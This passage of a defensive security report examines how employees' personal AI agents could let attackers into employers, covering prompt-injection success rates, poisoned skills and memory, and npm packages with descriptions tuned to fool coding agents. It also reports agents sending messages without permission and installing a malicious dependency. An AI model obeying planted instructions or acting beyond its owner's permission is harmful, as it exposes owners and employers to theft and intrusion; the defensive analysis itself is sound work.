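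Newer models have since replaced Opus 4.6 and the others in the live study, so anyone judging a personal agent needs the figure for the model it runs now. With OpenClaw, the owner chooses the model and can change it overnight. The figure should also come from a test in which the attacker's text reaches the agent as it would in real use, such as in a web page or an email, and the card should state how many attempts the attacker had.

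A low success rate adds up over many attempts. Suppose that each malicious email has a 1% chance of fooling the planner's agent, and that the result of one email does not affect the chance of another. The chance that 100 emails all fail is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. That chance is just under 10% after ten emails and over 99% after 500.

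Real attempts are rarely independent. An attacker who repeatedly sends the same text to the same model will often get the same result. A success rate of 1% could mean that every text works one time in a hundred, or that one text in a hundred nearly always works and the rest never do. In the second case, the attacker gains nothing by repeating a failed text and would have to try different ones.

Anthropic's card for the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 shows how large the difference can be. On a test built by the security company Gray Swan, an attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates for ten and a hundred would have been about 38% and 99%. Some tasks were evidently much harder to attack than others, so further attempts kept failing on those.

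An attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than a calculation that treats attempts as independent suggests, and an employer that notices an early attempt can block the sender before the rest arrive. Attempts are also not independent when one message goes to 100 employees whose agents use the same model, because a message that fools one agent may fool most of them. The average would still be one success per hundred messages, but the employer would probably see none for months and then dozens at once.

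## Judging whether states already use personal agents as a way in

Many reports now mention state hackers and AI agents together, but they describe very different events. Hackers may run their own agent, tamper with software that other people's agents install, or take over someone else's agent. An employer can easily mistake evidence of one for evidence of another. The table sorts the published evidence into four grades, ending with the event that would worry the water company most.

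| Grade | What happens | What it means for an employer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agents as state tools | A state actor uses its own AI agent to attack someone | Attacks may come faster, whether or not any employee has an agent |
| 2. Attacks on developers' software | A state actor tampers with software that AI developers and coding agents install | Staff who program, or whose agents do, may install the hackers' code |
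| 3. Crime against personal agents | Criminals infect personal agents or steal their files | The weaknesses are real, and a state could use them too |
| 4. State entry through a personal agent | A state actor gets into an employer through an employee's personal agent | The agent has served as a pivot |

Published cases exist for every grade except state entry through a personal agent.

### Agents that work for the hackers

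In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using Claude to run a spying campaign, which it described that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. It believes a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese cyber spies used Claude AI to automate 90% of their attack*, the roughly thirty targets included technology and chemical companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and the hackers got into a few of them. The hackers were using Claude as their own tool, so banning AI agents from its network would not have made a target safer.

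The *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026) from TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro, covers state-aligned groups in the first half of 2026. One group, which TrendAI associates with Flax Typhoon, wrote malware by repeatedly prompting an AI model, and left the model's replies in the code. In Thailand, hackers used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to look for other machines and collect passwords on an organisation's internal network. TrendAI suspects a China-aligned group but lists the hackers as unknown.

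Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026) concluded that AI mostly added to established methods in the first half of 2026. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) had reached much the same conclusion in March, finding that hackers mainly used AI to produce text, code and media, while people still chose the targets. These findings are already becoming outdated. Recorded Future pointed to a July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which autonomous agents found and exploited weaknesses with little human help. In October, Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026) reported that North Korean groups were expanding their use of AI, some much more than others.

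Anthropic's next misuse report, *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), covers suspected state groups as well as criminals and political activists. CyberScoop describes one of the report's cases, a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than twenty organisations, and relays the report's conclusion that AI has removed state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals. If so, an employer can no longer infer much about who broke in from the skill of the attack.

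Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, reports that state-linked hackers experimented with OpenClaw alongside deliberately vulnerable test systems. Google took this as a sign that they wanted to make their attack code more reliable before using it. The finding is easy to misread, because these hackers were OpenClaw's users, like the engineer, and the experiments did not involve anyone else's agent. The report also describes APT27, a group linked to China, using Google's Gemini model to help write software that was probably for managing a relay network. The software listed routers among the devices it could handle.

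### PromptMink

Programmers build much of their software from packages, which are ready-made code that they download from public registries. The main registry for JavaScript is npm. A package can require other packages, called dependencies, which the computer also installs. Coding agents also choose and install packages, sometimes without their users looking closely at the choice.

*Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes how malware got into openpaw-graveyard, an autonomous agent that trades cryptocurrency. On 28 February 2026, a change to the agent's code added a package that offered useful cryptocurrency functions. That package contained no malware, but one of its dependencies did. The malware copied passwords and keys from the computer it ran on, and these could open the user's cryptocurrency wallets. The public record of the change lists Claude Opus as co-author.

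Pezo works for ReversingLabs, a company that sells software for checking packages, and calls the campaign PromptMink. It ran for at least seven months and used 60 packages in more than 300 versions. When npm removed one malicious package in October 2025, the hackers published a replacement the same day. The harmless-looking package that pointed to the malicious one stayed up and kept its reputation. Later versions copied whole projects, including their source code, and gave the hackers a way back into the computer. If the project belonged to an employer, the employer would lose more from this than from a stolen wallet.

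Pezo suspects that coding agents were the real targets, because the hackers wrote long descriptions praising how well each package did its job. An agent looking for a package reads these descriptions and may believe them. The hackers can also test a description on the same model their victims use and revise it until the model recommends the package, which they can't do with a particular human programmer. A description that works on one copy of a model will probably work on many, just as one malicious email may fool most of a company's agents.

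The evidence that the hackers succeeded with agents is weaker. The co-author label shows that Claude took part in the change, but not whether Claude found the package itself or the programmer asked for it by name. ReversingLabs says the packages have fooled coding agents more successfully than people. Pezo describes only two cases of someone using the packages, and both involved AI. That could easily be because the AI systems left visible traces, a co-author label in one case and a public post in the other. A person who installed the same package would normally leave neither.

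ReversingLabs attributes PromptMink to Famous Chollima, the North Korean group behind Contagious Interview. Its reasons include the hackers' hosting service, how they arranged their servers, their interest in cryptocurrency and their patience in developing a single package for six months. The server arrangement is more distinctive than the hosting service, which anyone can use, or the interest in cryptocurrency, which many thieves share. Pezo writes that the signs "strongly suggest" the group, but gives no formal confidence level.

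The public post seems to have come from a personal agent. In January 2026 a bot named Zora wrote on Moltbook, the social network for agents, that it had created a memecoin, a cryptocurrency that people make largely as a joke. It said the hackers' harmless-looking package had a function it needed. By then that package had been pulling in malware for months. Zora's human owner also commented publicly on the episode, which makes it less likely that the bot made the story up.

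This is the closest published case to a state entering an employer through a personal agent. Software from North Korean hackers apparently reached a private person's agent because the agent was looking for something useful. But the case did not involve an employer, and Pezo does not describe what, if anything, the hackers took from Zora's owner. An agent like the engineer's, which can use a terminal, can also install packages. Requiring a person to approve each new package and its dependencies would probably have helped in both cases, provided the person looked beyond the first package, which was harmless. Keeping keys out of the folders where an agent works would have left less to steal.

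### Mastra

Mastra is a free toolkit for building AI agents. On 17 June 2026 hackers used the account of someone with publishing rights to release tampered versions of its packages. SecurityWeek's *North Korean Hackers Blamed for Mastra NPM Supply Chain Attack* reports that they released 141 packages in 45 minutes, and that these packages are usually downloaded about eight million times a week, or nearly 48,000 times an hour. Automated systems make many of these downloads, though, and one computer may download dozens of the packages.

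Each tampered package had a new dependency with a name similar to a popular date library's. According to Microsoft's *Postinstall payload inside Mastra npm supply chain compromise* (2026), the malware ran during installation, so a computer was at risk even if nobody used the package. The malware looked for 166 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet and let the hackers send further instructions. On some valuable machines, they installed a second tool and took control by hand.

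Microsoft first published its findings without firmly naming a culprit, but two days after the attack it attributed the campaign with high confidence to Sapphire Sleet, a North Korean group that mainly robs financial and cryptocurrency businesses. The servers the hackers used and their behaviour after getting in matched the group's earlier campaigns.

Sapphire Sleet may have chosen Mastra because it was widely used and had an account the hackers could take over, rather than because of AI. On 31 March the group had tampered with another such project, Axios, a JavaScript package that programs use to fetch data from the internet. Axios has more than 100 million downloads a week and no particular connection with AI. TrendAI detected malware from that attack more than 100 times, in 21 countries, in organisations that included governments and healthcare providers.

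Microsoft noticed the tampered version of the main Mastra package because it came from a person's account with an anonymous email address, while earlier versions came from the project's automated release system. The stolen account would probably have been useless if the registry had accepted releases only from that system. Users could have protected themselves by staying on a version they had already checked or by preventing packages from running programs during installation, both of which Microsoft recommends.

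PromptMink and Mastra both involve North Korean groups looking for cryptocurrency. They are good evidence that a state actor will attack the software AI developers use, but they are little help in judging whether Chinese or Russian spies are doing the same.

Criminals have used the method too, and Google explains more clearly in their case how it can lead into an organisation. In March 2026 a group called TeamPCP claimed to have compromised several software projects, including LiteLLM, which connects programs to different companies' AI models. The group stole cloud keys from affected systems and worked with extortion gangs to profit from them. Google's investigators also saw attackers trying to move from compromised AI software into the wider network. That software was part of organisations' own systems, so no employee's personal agent was involved. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools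 Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports that by September Google regarded AI coding tools as a prime target.

### Where crime and state hacking meet

Criminals have published malicious OpenClaw skills and copied agents' files. Recorded Future reports that some have also distributed infostealers through fake OpenClaw installers that appeared in web searches. Google considers malicious skills opportunistic, since the attacker doesn't choose who installs them, but thinks they are easy enough to make that many kinds of attackers could use them.

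It isn't always possible to tell whether a theft by criminals ended up serving a state. TrendAI found that many state-aligned groups now rent malware or share tools, which hides who is behind an intrusion. A state actor could also buy what an ordinary thief has stolen. The forum advertisement for the chief executive's computer would have looked the same whether the eventual buyer was an extortionist or an intelligence service. A state could therefore already have gained entry through a personal agent in a case known publicly only as a theft by unknown criminals.

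### Why there may be no public case

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of a state actor getting into an employer's systems through an employee's personal agent. Such a report would be easy to miss because it might use one of OpenClaw's older names or mention only "an AI assistant". Hacker groups also go by several names. TrendAI refers to Famous Chollima as Void Dokkaebi, and The Hacker News also lists it as Shifty Corsair. A search for newer cases would need to cover all of these names.

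iAfrica's *Google warns of rising AI use by state-backed hackers in late 2025* reports that Google had seen no state-backed groups directly attacking advanced AI models or generative AI products. This doesn't settle whether states already use personal agents as a way in, because it covers the last three months of 2025, before OpenClaw became popular, and because an attack on Google's or OpenAI's products is different from an attack on one person's agent.

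One explanation for the missing case is that states have easier ways in. Recorded Future counted 215 software flaws that attackers exploited in the first half of 2026, 34% more than a year earlier. Attackers could use 142 of them over a network without logging in. Volt Typhoon usually entered through equipment with flaws like these, which didn't require knowing anything about its victims' employees.

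Even a state that wants a particular person's mailbox can get it without an agent. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, describes a Russia-linked campaign in which victims sign in on Google's genuine login page and the hackers collect the resulting tokens, which open the victims' accounts whether or not they have installed OpenClaw. CERT-EU also passes on a Ukrainian warning that hackers linked to Sandworm, a Russian group, had been posing as recruiters since at least May 2026. They approach IT staff and system administrators, who tend to have more access than an ordinary employee's agent.

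Publishing a malicious skill on ClawHub cost almost nothing in early 2026, but finding a useful victim is difficult. The victim must work for the right institution, run a personal agent and have linked it to something at work. A firewall identifiable as the institution's is much easier to find.

That difficulty matters less to hackers who infect many people and sort through them afterwards. APT28 did this with home routers, and the hackers who reached 3CX seem to have done it with a trading program. North Korean groups seeking money can be especially flexible about their targets, so if a first case becomes public, it will more likely involve a software developer and a cryptocurrency company than a water utility.

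The other explanation is that such an entry has happened and nobody has recognised it. An agent reading a mailbox at night may not look unusual, because that is what its owner set it up to do, and the employer can't examine an agent that runs on a home computer. Recorded Future's general finding for early 2026 was that attackers preferred tools and services that already belonged in their victims' environment. In an example from TrendAI that doesn't involve agents, malware from a China-aligned group communicates through unsent drafts in a Microsoft 365 mailbox, so it sends no suspicious email.

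Other state campaigns have stayed hidden for long periods. The KV botnet had been running for nearly two years, possibly longer, when Lumen made it public. APT28's interception of router traffic became public eleven months after the earliest activity Lumen saw. In June 2026 Google revealed that a China-linked group had spied on academic, medical and military research institutions in North America for several years, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*. OpenClaw has been popular for only about ten months, and Muse has existed for less than three.

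The Mastra attack became public within days, but it was quite different in kind. Anyone could inspect the tampered packages, and Microsoft was already watching the registry for unusual releases, whereas outsiders can't inspect a company's mailboxes.

How much the lack of public reports should reassure an employer depends on how likely a real case is to become public. Suppose someone starts by thinking there is a 30% chance that at least one such entry has happened. If an entry had only a 20% chance of becoming public by now, finding no report should lower the estimate to about 26%. If that chance were 80%, the estimate should fall to about 8%. The 30% is only an illustration, but the delays with routers suggest that the chance of a single, careful intrusion becoming public is closer to 20% than to 80%.

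However, secrecy could explain the absence of any case, so it isn't a good reason for an employer to believe every fear. A large campaign, such as Contagious Interview with its 30,000 devices, is harder to hide than one intrusion. If a state had been entering many employers through personal agents for most of 2026, some of those employers would probably have noticed.

The lack of a clear criminal case is stronger evidence. Criminals who extort or boast tend to expose their own intrusions, as in the Uber and Snowflake cases. If personal agents were already an easy way into employers, at least a few victims of criminals should have complained in public. So far, organisations have mostly reported large AI bills. Some cases may have been recorded as something else, since an investigator who finds an infostealer on a home computer may record a stolen password and never check for an agent.

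States are unlikely to be using personal agents often to break into employers. Isolated break-ins are quite possible, and the public record would probably look much the same whether or not they had happened.

### What would settle it

A convincing case would need evidence from both the employee's computer and the employer's systems. The agent's transcript might show an instruction that its owner never gave, or the computer might contain a skill that the owner installed without knowing what it did. The employer's logs would then have to show that the agent's access grant or key was used to enter a work system shortly afterwards. Investigators would also have to link the intruder to a state, state how confident they are, and base the link on more than the attack's sophistication.

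For a break-in to count, the agent must have made a difference. That would be true if the browser had no work login and the hackers could get in only with a refresh token from the agent's folder, or if notes in that folder led them to a server they would otherwise have missed. If they controlled the whole computer and took the work session from its browser, finding OpenClaw on the same machine would prove very little.

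Evidence about the hackers' intentions could appear before any victim is known. Investigators sometimes obtain a group's own records, as Expel did with the fake recruiters' database. A list of stolen agent files sorted by employer would be strong evidence that a state actor saw agents as a way in. So would an automated filter like the one APT28 used on routers, if it picked out agents with work accounts. A malicious skill traced to a state would be weaker evidence, because North Korean groups might publish one just to steal cryptocurrency.

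Supporting the easier-routes explanation would require people to look for intrusions through personal agents and not find them. Companies such as Mandiant investigate large numbers of intrusions every year. If they recorded in each case whether a personal agent held work credentials and whether the intruder had used them, a year of negative answers would be much stronger evidence than the current lack of reports. Meta and OpenAI, which host agents, can see sign-ins to their users' agents that employers can't. Without naming users, they could publish how many of those accounts state actors had entered.

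## Choosing a threat model and seeing what the agent-specific ones add

A threat model describes who might attack something, how they could get in and what would stop them. An employer uses one to decide which defences to pay for first. The water company, for example, has to decide whether defences against stolen passwords would also protect the engineer's agent or whether the agent needs its own.

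MITRE ATT&CK, the model many security teams already use, covers attacks on all kinds of computers. Several newer models deal only with AI systems or agents. An agent-specific model is worth adding if it helps an employer find a defence they would have missed using ATT&CK alone.

### The router and 3CX cases in ATT&CK

ATT&CK is a public catalogue of hackers' methods, which the American non-profit MITRE (2026) builds from observations of real attacks. Each method, or technique, has a page that names hackers who have used it and lists ways to prevent and detect it. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October release, version 20, has 227 techniques for ordinary business systems and 78 for industrial control systems, such as those that run a water company's pumps.

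MITRE's *Valid Accounts* (2017) covers the technique of using a real account to get in, stay in or gain extra rights. Its examples include the 3CX attack, in which hackers used an employee's VPN login. It also lists Volt Typhoon, which relied mainly on valid logins to keep its access, and Lapsus$, which used stolen passwords and session tokens.

Hijacked routers belong under another technique, Compromise Infrastructure: Network Devices. MITRE uses it for hackers who take over a device, such as a home router, mainly to help them attack someone else, which is almost exactly the definition of a relay. ATT&CK treats this technique as preparation for an attack and Valid Accounts as a way in, so an analyst who follows the catalogue will not count the KV botnet's routers as break-ins at employers. APT28's campaign fits the technique less well because the group wanted the traffic of some people behind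 the routers. ATT&CK splits such a campaign into several techniques, including intercepting traffic and using stolen access tokens.

MITRE ATT&CK lists eighteen techniques for 3CX, and most of them describe how the malware worked. Only Valid Accounts covers the step from the employee's computer into the company, and the entry omits that the login came from a privately owned machine. The omission may only reflect what investigators published, since MITRE says its campaign pages include only techniques from public reports. One defence MITRE recommends against Valid Accounts is to refuse logins from devices that do not meet the employer's rules. 3CX could have chosen that defence without knowing about X_TRADER, and it would probably have kept the hackers out of the VPN.

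The same defences cover much of what can go wrong with an agent. If an infostealer copies the refresh token for the engineer's mailbox and a hacker uses it from another machine, the agent's only role was to store the token. ATT&CK already lists techniques for taking credentials from files and using stolen access tokens.

MITRE is also adding AI to the catalogue. One recent entry describes a breach of Mexican government systems in which the hacker had Claude Code log in with stolen credentials, and MITRE lists that step under Valid Accounts too. Version 20 added techniques aimed at AI. Rees's study guide, *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, lists prompt injection among nine additions. Employers whose security products use an older version will not have these techniques.

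### Models written for AI systems and agents

The most official of the agent-specific models is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published on 1 May 2026. The directorate wrote it with five other agencies, from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They sort the risks into five categories:

- Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than it needs.
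- Design and configuration risks come from an insecure set-up, such as one that checks permissions only when the agent starts.
- Behaviour risks arise when an agent does something its owner did not intend, through its own error or because someone manipulated it.
- Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and other people's software.
- Accountability risks come from the difficulty of working out why an agent acted.

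In the agencies' hypothetical example of a privilege risk, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts. A hacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. In the logs, these look like normal actions by a trusted agent. Security people call such an agent a confused deputy, because someone without access gets it to misuse its own.

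Their main advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. With a personal agent, the task can be a poor guide to the risk. The planner's agent needed access to a private inbox and the work Slack just to make a to-do list. An employer that approved "low-risk tasks" without checking what the agent could access might allow the connections it is worried about.

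The agencies also write mainly for organisations that build or deploy agents. They want each agent to have its own identity and keys, and an entry in a register of approved agents. The engineer's agent has none of these, because the water company didn't set it up. The five categories still help describe what could go wrong with an unsanctioned agent, but the employer can't apply many of the recommended measures to it.

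OWASP (2025), a non-profit best known for its list of common web application weaknesses, released a Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises the main entries. In Agent Goal Hijack, malicious content changes an agent's goal. Other entries cover the misuse of legitimate tools, inherited credentials, tampered add-ons, unsafe code and poisoned memory. The list also includes failures that spread between agents, which matter less when a person runs only one.

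OWASP links its entries to incidents, such as hidden prompts that made AI assistants leak data. The list is a good checklist, but employers can't infer from its order how often each problem occurs. Employers should also check which list a security company is using. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) compares OpenClaw with an "OWASP Top 10" whose headings differ from OWASP's. The paper's fourth risk is missing human approval, while OWASP's is the supply chain.

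MITRE's model for AI systems, ATLAS, is modeled on ATT&CK but also grades the evidence for each technique. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), a technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" if a hacker has used it in a real incident.

In February 2026, MITRE (2026) applied ATLAS to four OpenClaw cases. Two were the exposed control pages and the link that gave away the owner's token. In the third, researchers put a poisoned skill on the marketplace, used weaknesses in the site to make it look trustworthy, and recorded more than 4,000 downloads within an hour. In the fourth, the security company HiddenLayer built a web page that made OpenClaw run a program, which planted lasting instructions for the agent to take new commands from a remote server.

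All four cases came from researchers, not criminals. MITRE graded most of the techniques "demonstrated". It graded tampering with the supply chain, which includes skills, and sending data out through an agent's tools as "realized". The grades cover use of a technique against any system, so "realized" does not by itself mean that hackers have used it against OpenClaw.

Several of MITRE's descriptions of OpenClaw's weaknesses match the Palo Alto Networks table word for word. Palo Alto Networks had published its post eleven days earlier, so these are not independent findings. According to one shared description, destructive operations require no approval. But in MITRE's account of the malicious link, an attacker could switch off user confirmation, so some approval step must have existed.

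In the simplest model, from *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), an attacker may be able to steal data through an agent that has access to private data, reads content the attacker could have written, and can communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of these should prevent that kind of theft. The planner's agent has all three. A mailbox alone contains private data and untrusted content, because anyone can email it. Stopping the agent from sending mail would therefore help only if it also had no browser or other tool that could send information out.

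The trifecta is quick to apply, but it covers only data theft. An agent that deletes files or changes something on the flow-meter server can do harm without sending anything out. The trifecta also does not cover an infostealer, which takes the files without involving the agent.

The table applies each model to the same five cases. MITRE classified some of these itself, and the other matches are judgements.

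| Case | ATT&CK | Joint guidance | OWASP | ATLAS | Lethal trifecta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KV botnet's routers | Compromise Infrastructure: Network Devices | Outside its scope | No match | No match | Does not apply |
| 3CX | Supply Chain Compromise, then Valid Accounts | Outside its scope | No match | No match | Does not apply |
| Infostealer copies an agent's files | Unsecured Credentials, then Valid Accounts if the thief logs in | Privilege risk | Identity and Privilege Abuse | Credentials from AI Agent Configuration | Does not apply |
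| Malicious skill installs an infostealer | Supply Chain Compromise | Structural risk | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | AI Supply Chain Compromise | Does not apply |
| HiddenLayer's web page plants instructions | Prompt injection, apparently only since version 20 | Behaviour risk | Agent Goal Hijack | LLM Prompt Injection | Applies if the agent also holds private data |

The agent-specific models don't help an employer understand the routers or 3CX. For the stolen files and the malicious skill, they mostly rename theft and tampering that ATT&CK already covered, though the new names may help someone searching for advice about agents. They were clearly ahead of ATT&CK only on the planted instructions.

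### Testing the claimed additions

Writers on agent security often claim that agents bring new kinds of risk, and five of these claims are relevant to the water company. One way to test them is to ask whether the usual defences against a stolen login would still work. For Valid Accounts, these include multi-factor authentication, allowing only approved devices, and monitoring for logins at unusual times or from unusual places.

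The claim with the best evidence is that attackers can influence an agent by planting instructions in ordinary content it reads. HiddenLayer demonstrated this on OpenClaw, and live tests by Wang and colleagues showed that planted text can greatly increase how often an agent does something harmful. The usual defences do little against planted text. Someone with a stolen password has to sign in, which gives the employer a chance to refuse or notice the login. Planted text requires no new login because the agent is already using access that its owner approved.

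Prompt injection resembles phishing, which also relies on text that persuades its reader to do something harmful. But staff can learn to be suspicious, or phone a colleague about a strange request, whereas a model can't reliably tell whose instructions it is reading. Filters have a similar difficulty. *Securing agentic AI*, from the British security company NCC Group, reports that the AI-based scans OpenClaw had just adopted for skills failed to distinguish detailed skill instructions properly from prompt injection and raised many false alarms. A skill is supposed to tell the agent what to do, so a malicious one can look much like an honest one. Employers should treat prompt injection as a real addition to their threat model, even though no public case shows a state actor using it to enter an employer.

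**Memory that outlasts a clean-up.** Palo Alto Networks argues that memory should be added to the three parts of Willison's trifecta. An attacker could plant text that has no effect until weeks later, or several harmless-looking pieces that the agent eventually combines. Some of the 3CX hackers' malware also stayed inactive until a random date one to four weeks ahead. With an agent, though, the hostile material can be a sentence in its notes, which antivirus software has little reason to flag. MITRE says that OpenClaw stores web text, the owner's commands and the output of skills in the same way, with no expiry date or record of how far to trust each.

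Tests have shown that planted notes can affect later sessions. MITRE graded memory poisoning "demonstrated" on 9 February 2026, but a third-party summary called *MITRE ATLAS* reports that Microsoft confirmed it in real use that month. There is no public case of a planted note surviving an employer's clean-up, and Palo Alto Networks gives no example of an attack hidden in pieces, so both remain conjecture. Cancelling the agent's access to work accounts would stop a bad note from affecting them until the employee reconnected the agent. Someone has to check or discard the notes before then, which is a small addition to the clean-up but easy to forget.

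**Acting under the owner's name.** The agent's messages can look like the engineer's own in Slack, which makes an intruder using the agent hard to spot. This problem is old, since the 3CX hackers also looked like an employee. But now the agent may be responsible with no intruder involved. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) collects users' complaints about OpenClaw. One user who had connected it to Discord and Telegram reported that it began sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. There is good evidence for this kind of confusion, and this confusion makes a strange message a weaker sign of a break-in than it used to be.

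**Constant operation.** Activity at unusual hours is a less useful warning of a break-in if an agent routinely checks mail at three in the morning. Another user in the same collection reported that an agent had repeated a failing task for six hours overnight, using about two million tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for). An agent can therefore go wrong while nobody is watching, though in this case the result was a bill rather than a break-in. Whether hackers gain much from an agent running all night is still conjecture, especially as home routers are always on too.

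**An agent holds many credentials in one place.** The exposed control pages showed this, so the evidence is solid. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that the data and keys gathered in an agent make it an attractive target. But the stolen data that Okta studied suggests that browsers already gather credentials on a larger scale. Limiting and cancelling access works much the same for an agent's tokens as for a browser's. Compared with a browser, an agent mainly makes theft more convenient.

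### The sceptic's case

A sceptic could accept all of this and still argue that most of the trouble comes from old kinds of weakness that also appear in a new program. The best numbers for that view come from an October 2026 study by Akhond and colleagues, who searched more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July and 358 issues labelled as security-related on OpenClaw's GitHub page. Two AI models picked out likely Reddit posts, and people checked those and the GitHub issues, leaving 162 posts and 180 issues.

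The researchers then matched each report to the Common Weakness Enumeration, MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses, which is much older than personal agents. They found 521 instances of 59 types. Four groups accounted for 82% of them:

| Group | Instances | Share | Typical report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | 184 | 35.3% | A control page open to strangers, or an agent with too many permissions |
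| Data exposure | 96 | 18.4% | Keys or chats that outsiders could read |
| Injection | 87 | 16.7% | Untrusted text that the program or the model acted on |
| Unsafe execution | 61 | 11.7% | An add-on from a stranger that ran with the agent's access |

Most of these would be familiar to anyone who has secured a web server, and so would the remedies. The researchers found 543 suggestions in the comments on the Reddit posts, and the most common, at 27%, was to limit access. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly advise organisations to deal with AI within their existing security frameworks, because AI systems are still IT systems.

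But the study can't show that nothing is new, because it sorted reports into an existing catalogue, where a new problem ends up in the nearest old category. The injection group, for example, was largely about prompt injection on Reddit, but on GitHub it more often involved ordinary failures to check input. A developer can usually fix a missing input check with an update, but no update yet makes a model ignore every planted instruction. The 87 instances include both, so the total does not show how many need a new kind of defence.

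The reports also come from users and developers, and the researchers didn't confirm that attackers could exploit each weakness, so a worried owner's post can count as much as an actual leak. Public forums leave out incidents that employers keep private. The study covers only OpenClaw, so it gives no figures for hosted agents such as Muse. The 35.3% is not the share of attacks that use weak access control.

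### The reply to the sceptic

Akhond and colleagues do not draw the sceptic's conclusion from their data. They regard the four smaller groups (stored secrets, network exposure, runaway resource use and poor monitoring), which together make up 18% of the instances, as mostly ordinary security hygiene. Access control, injection and unsafe execution make up 64%, and they consider these harder to fix because they follow from how an agent works. The remaining 18% is data exposure, which they see as often a consequence of the other failures.

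They also describe six ways in which an agent can make a familiar weakness worse. The model may choose a tool far more powerful than the request needs, so a small mistake in permissions can expose files or chats. A skill can inherit the owner's trust in the agent. Outside text can become an instruction, secrets can leak from stored context, a failing task can repeat unattended, and poor records can hide all of these problems.

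This explains well why the same weakness may do more damage in an agent, but it is the researchers' interpretation, and they did not count how many reports involved each of the six. The 64% also overestimates what is new, because the access group includes control pages that anyone could open, which a password fixes without any new theory of agents.

The sceptic is right about most of the reports and most of the work an employer has to do. The case against the sceptic is strongest for planted instructions, where ordinary defences fail for a reason that better passwords and timely software updates don't address. MITRE, which maintains both kinds of catalogue, takes a similar view, that traditional models remain essential but do not fully capture the attacks that AI makes possible.

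### When the ordinary model is enough

An employer can rely on ATT&CK alone if an attacker would have to steal a credential from the agent and use it elsewhere, but also needs an agent-specific model if the attacker could get what they want by having the agent act for them.

The employer can apply this before anything goes wrong by asking whether the agent reads anything that outsiders can write, and whether it can reach anything belonging to the employer through a connection, a saved login or a file. If either answer is no, the ordinary threat model is enough.

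An employee who uses Muse to plan holidays, with only a private mailbox connected, poses no special problem for the employer unless that mailbox can be used to reset a work password. An agent that reads only the company's own manuals and has no outside contact also poses no special problem, provided that outsiders cannot edit the manuals.

The answers are less obvious for a calendar. An agent with access only to the engineer's work calendar may seem safe, but outsiders can put text in the calendar by sending invitations. The water company should therefore answer yes to both questions. It can then use the trifecta to see whether the agent could leak meeting details, OWASP's list to look for other kinds of harm, and the ATLAS grades to check which of those harms hackers have actually caused.

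However an intruder gets in, ATT&CK is still the better guide to what happens next. In the 2015 attack on Ukraine's electricity supply, the Russian group Sandworm used valid accounts on the corporate network to gain more rights and move between systems. An intruder who got in through the engineer's agent would face the same task at the water company, so separating the office network from the pump controls would be just as important. Version 20 of ATT&CK includes recent attacks on American water utilities, which the company should study before it spends much time on the finer categories of agent risk.

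## Setting an employer's rules, limiting access and responding

In April 2026 Vercel, an American company that hosts websites for software developers, disclosed that a hacker had reached some of its internal systems through an employee's AI tool. The employee had used a work account to sign up for the AI Office Suite, a consumer product from Context.ai. According to Context.ai's *Security Update*, the employee granted it "Allow All" permissions, and Vercel's settings appear to have let these permissions apply to the company's Google Workspace. The hacker probably stole OAuth tokens from Context.ai and seems to have used one to get into Vercel's Workspace.

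Forrester's *Game Over For Trust* traces the theft to a Context.ai employee who downloaded a cheat for the online game Roblox that came with an infostealer. Paganini (2026) reports in *Third-party AI hack triggers Vercel breach, internal environments accessed* that the hacker took over the Vercel employee's account and exposed a limited amount of customer data. Someone linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters allegedly offered Vercel's data for sale, but Trend Micro lists that as unverified. None of these sources mentions state involvement.

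This is the closest published case to an employee's personal agent serving as a way into an employer, and it is an exception to the general lack of criminal cases. However, the hacker used the stored token directly and didn't need to mislead the AI, so a scheduling app with the same permissions would have been just as useful to them.

The water company could easily end up in Vercel's position. To avoid that, it needs to find the agents its staff use, decide which to allow, limit what those agents can access, monitor them, and be ready to cut off their access.

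### Finding the agents

The list of OAuth grants is the best place to start, because it is kept at the employer's end and covers approved apps wherever they run. Administrators can see which outside apps staff have approved and what each is allowed to do. Microsoft's tools also show how many people approved an app and whether Microsoft has verified its publisher. In its advice on OpenClaw, Microsoft recommends checking apps with extensive permissions, especially if those permissions have suddenly changed. Such a check could have found the AI Office Suite at Vercel, which a list of suppliers would have missed because Vercel was not a Context.ai customer.

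A grant review misses agents that use a signed-in browser, an SSH key or a forwarded copy of the mail, and nothing in the resulting list shows that they are missing. The water company could have someone in IT connect a harmless test agent in each of these ways and see which ones the review finds.

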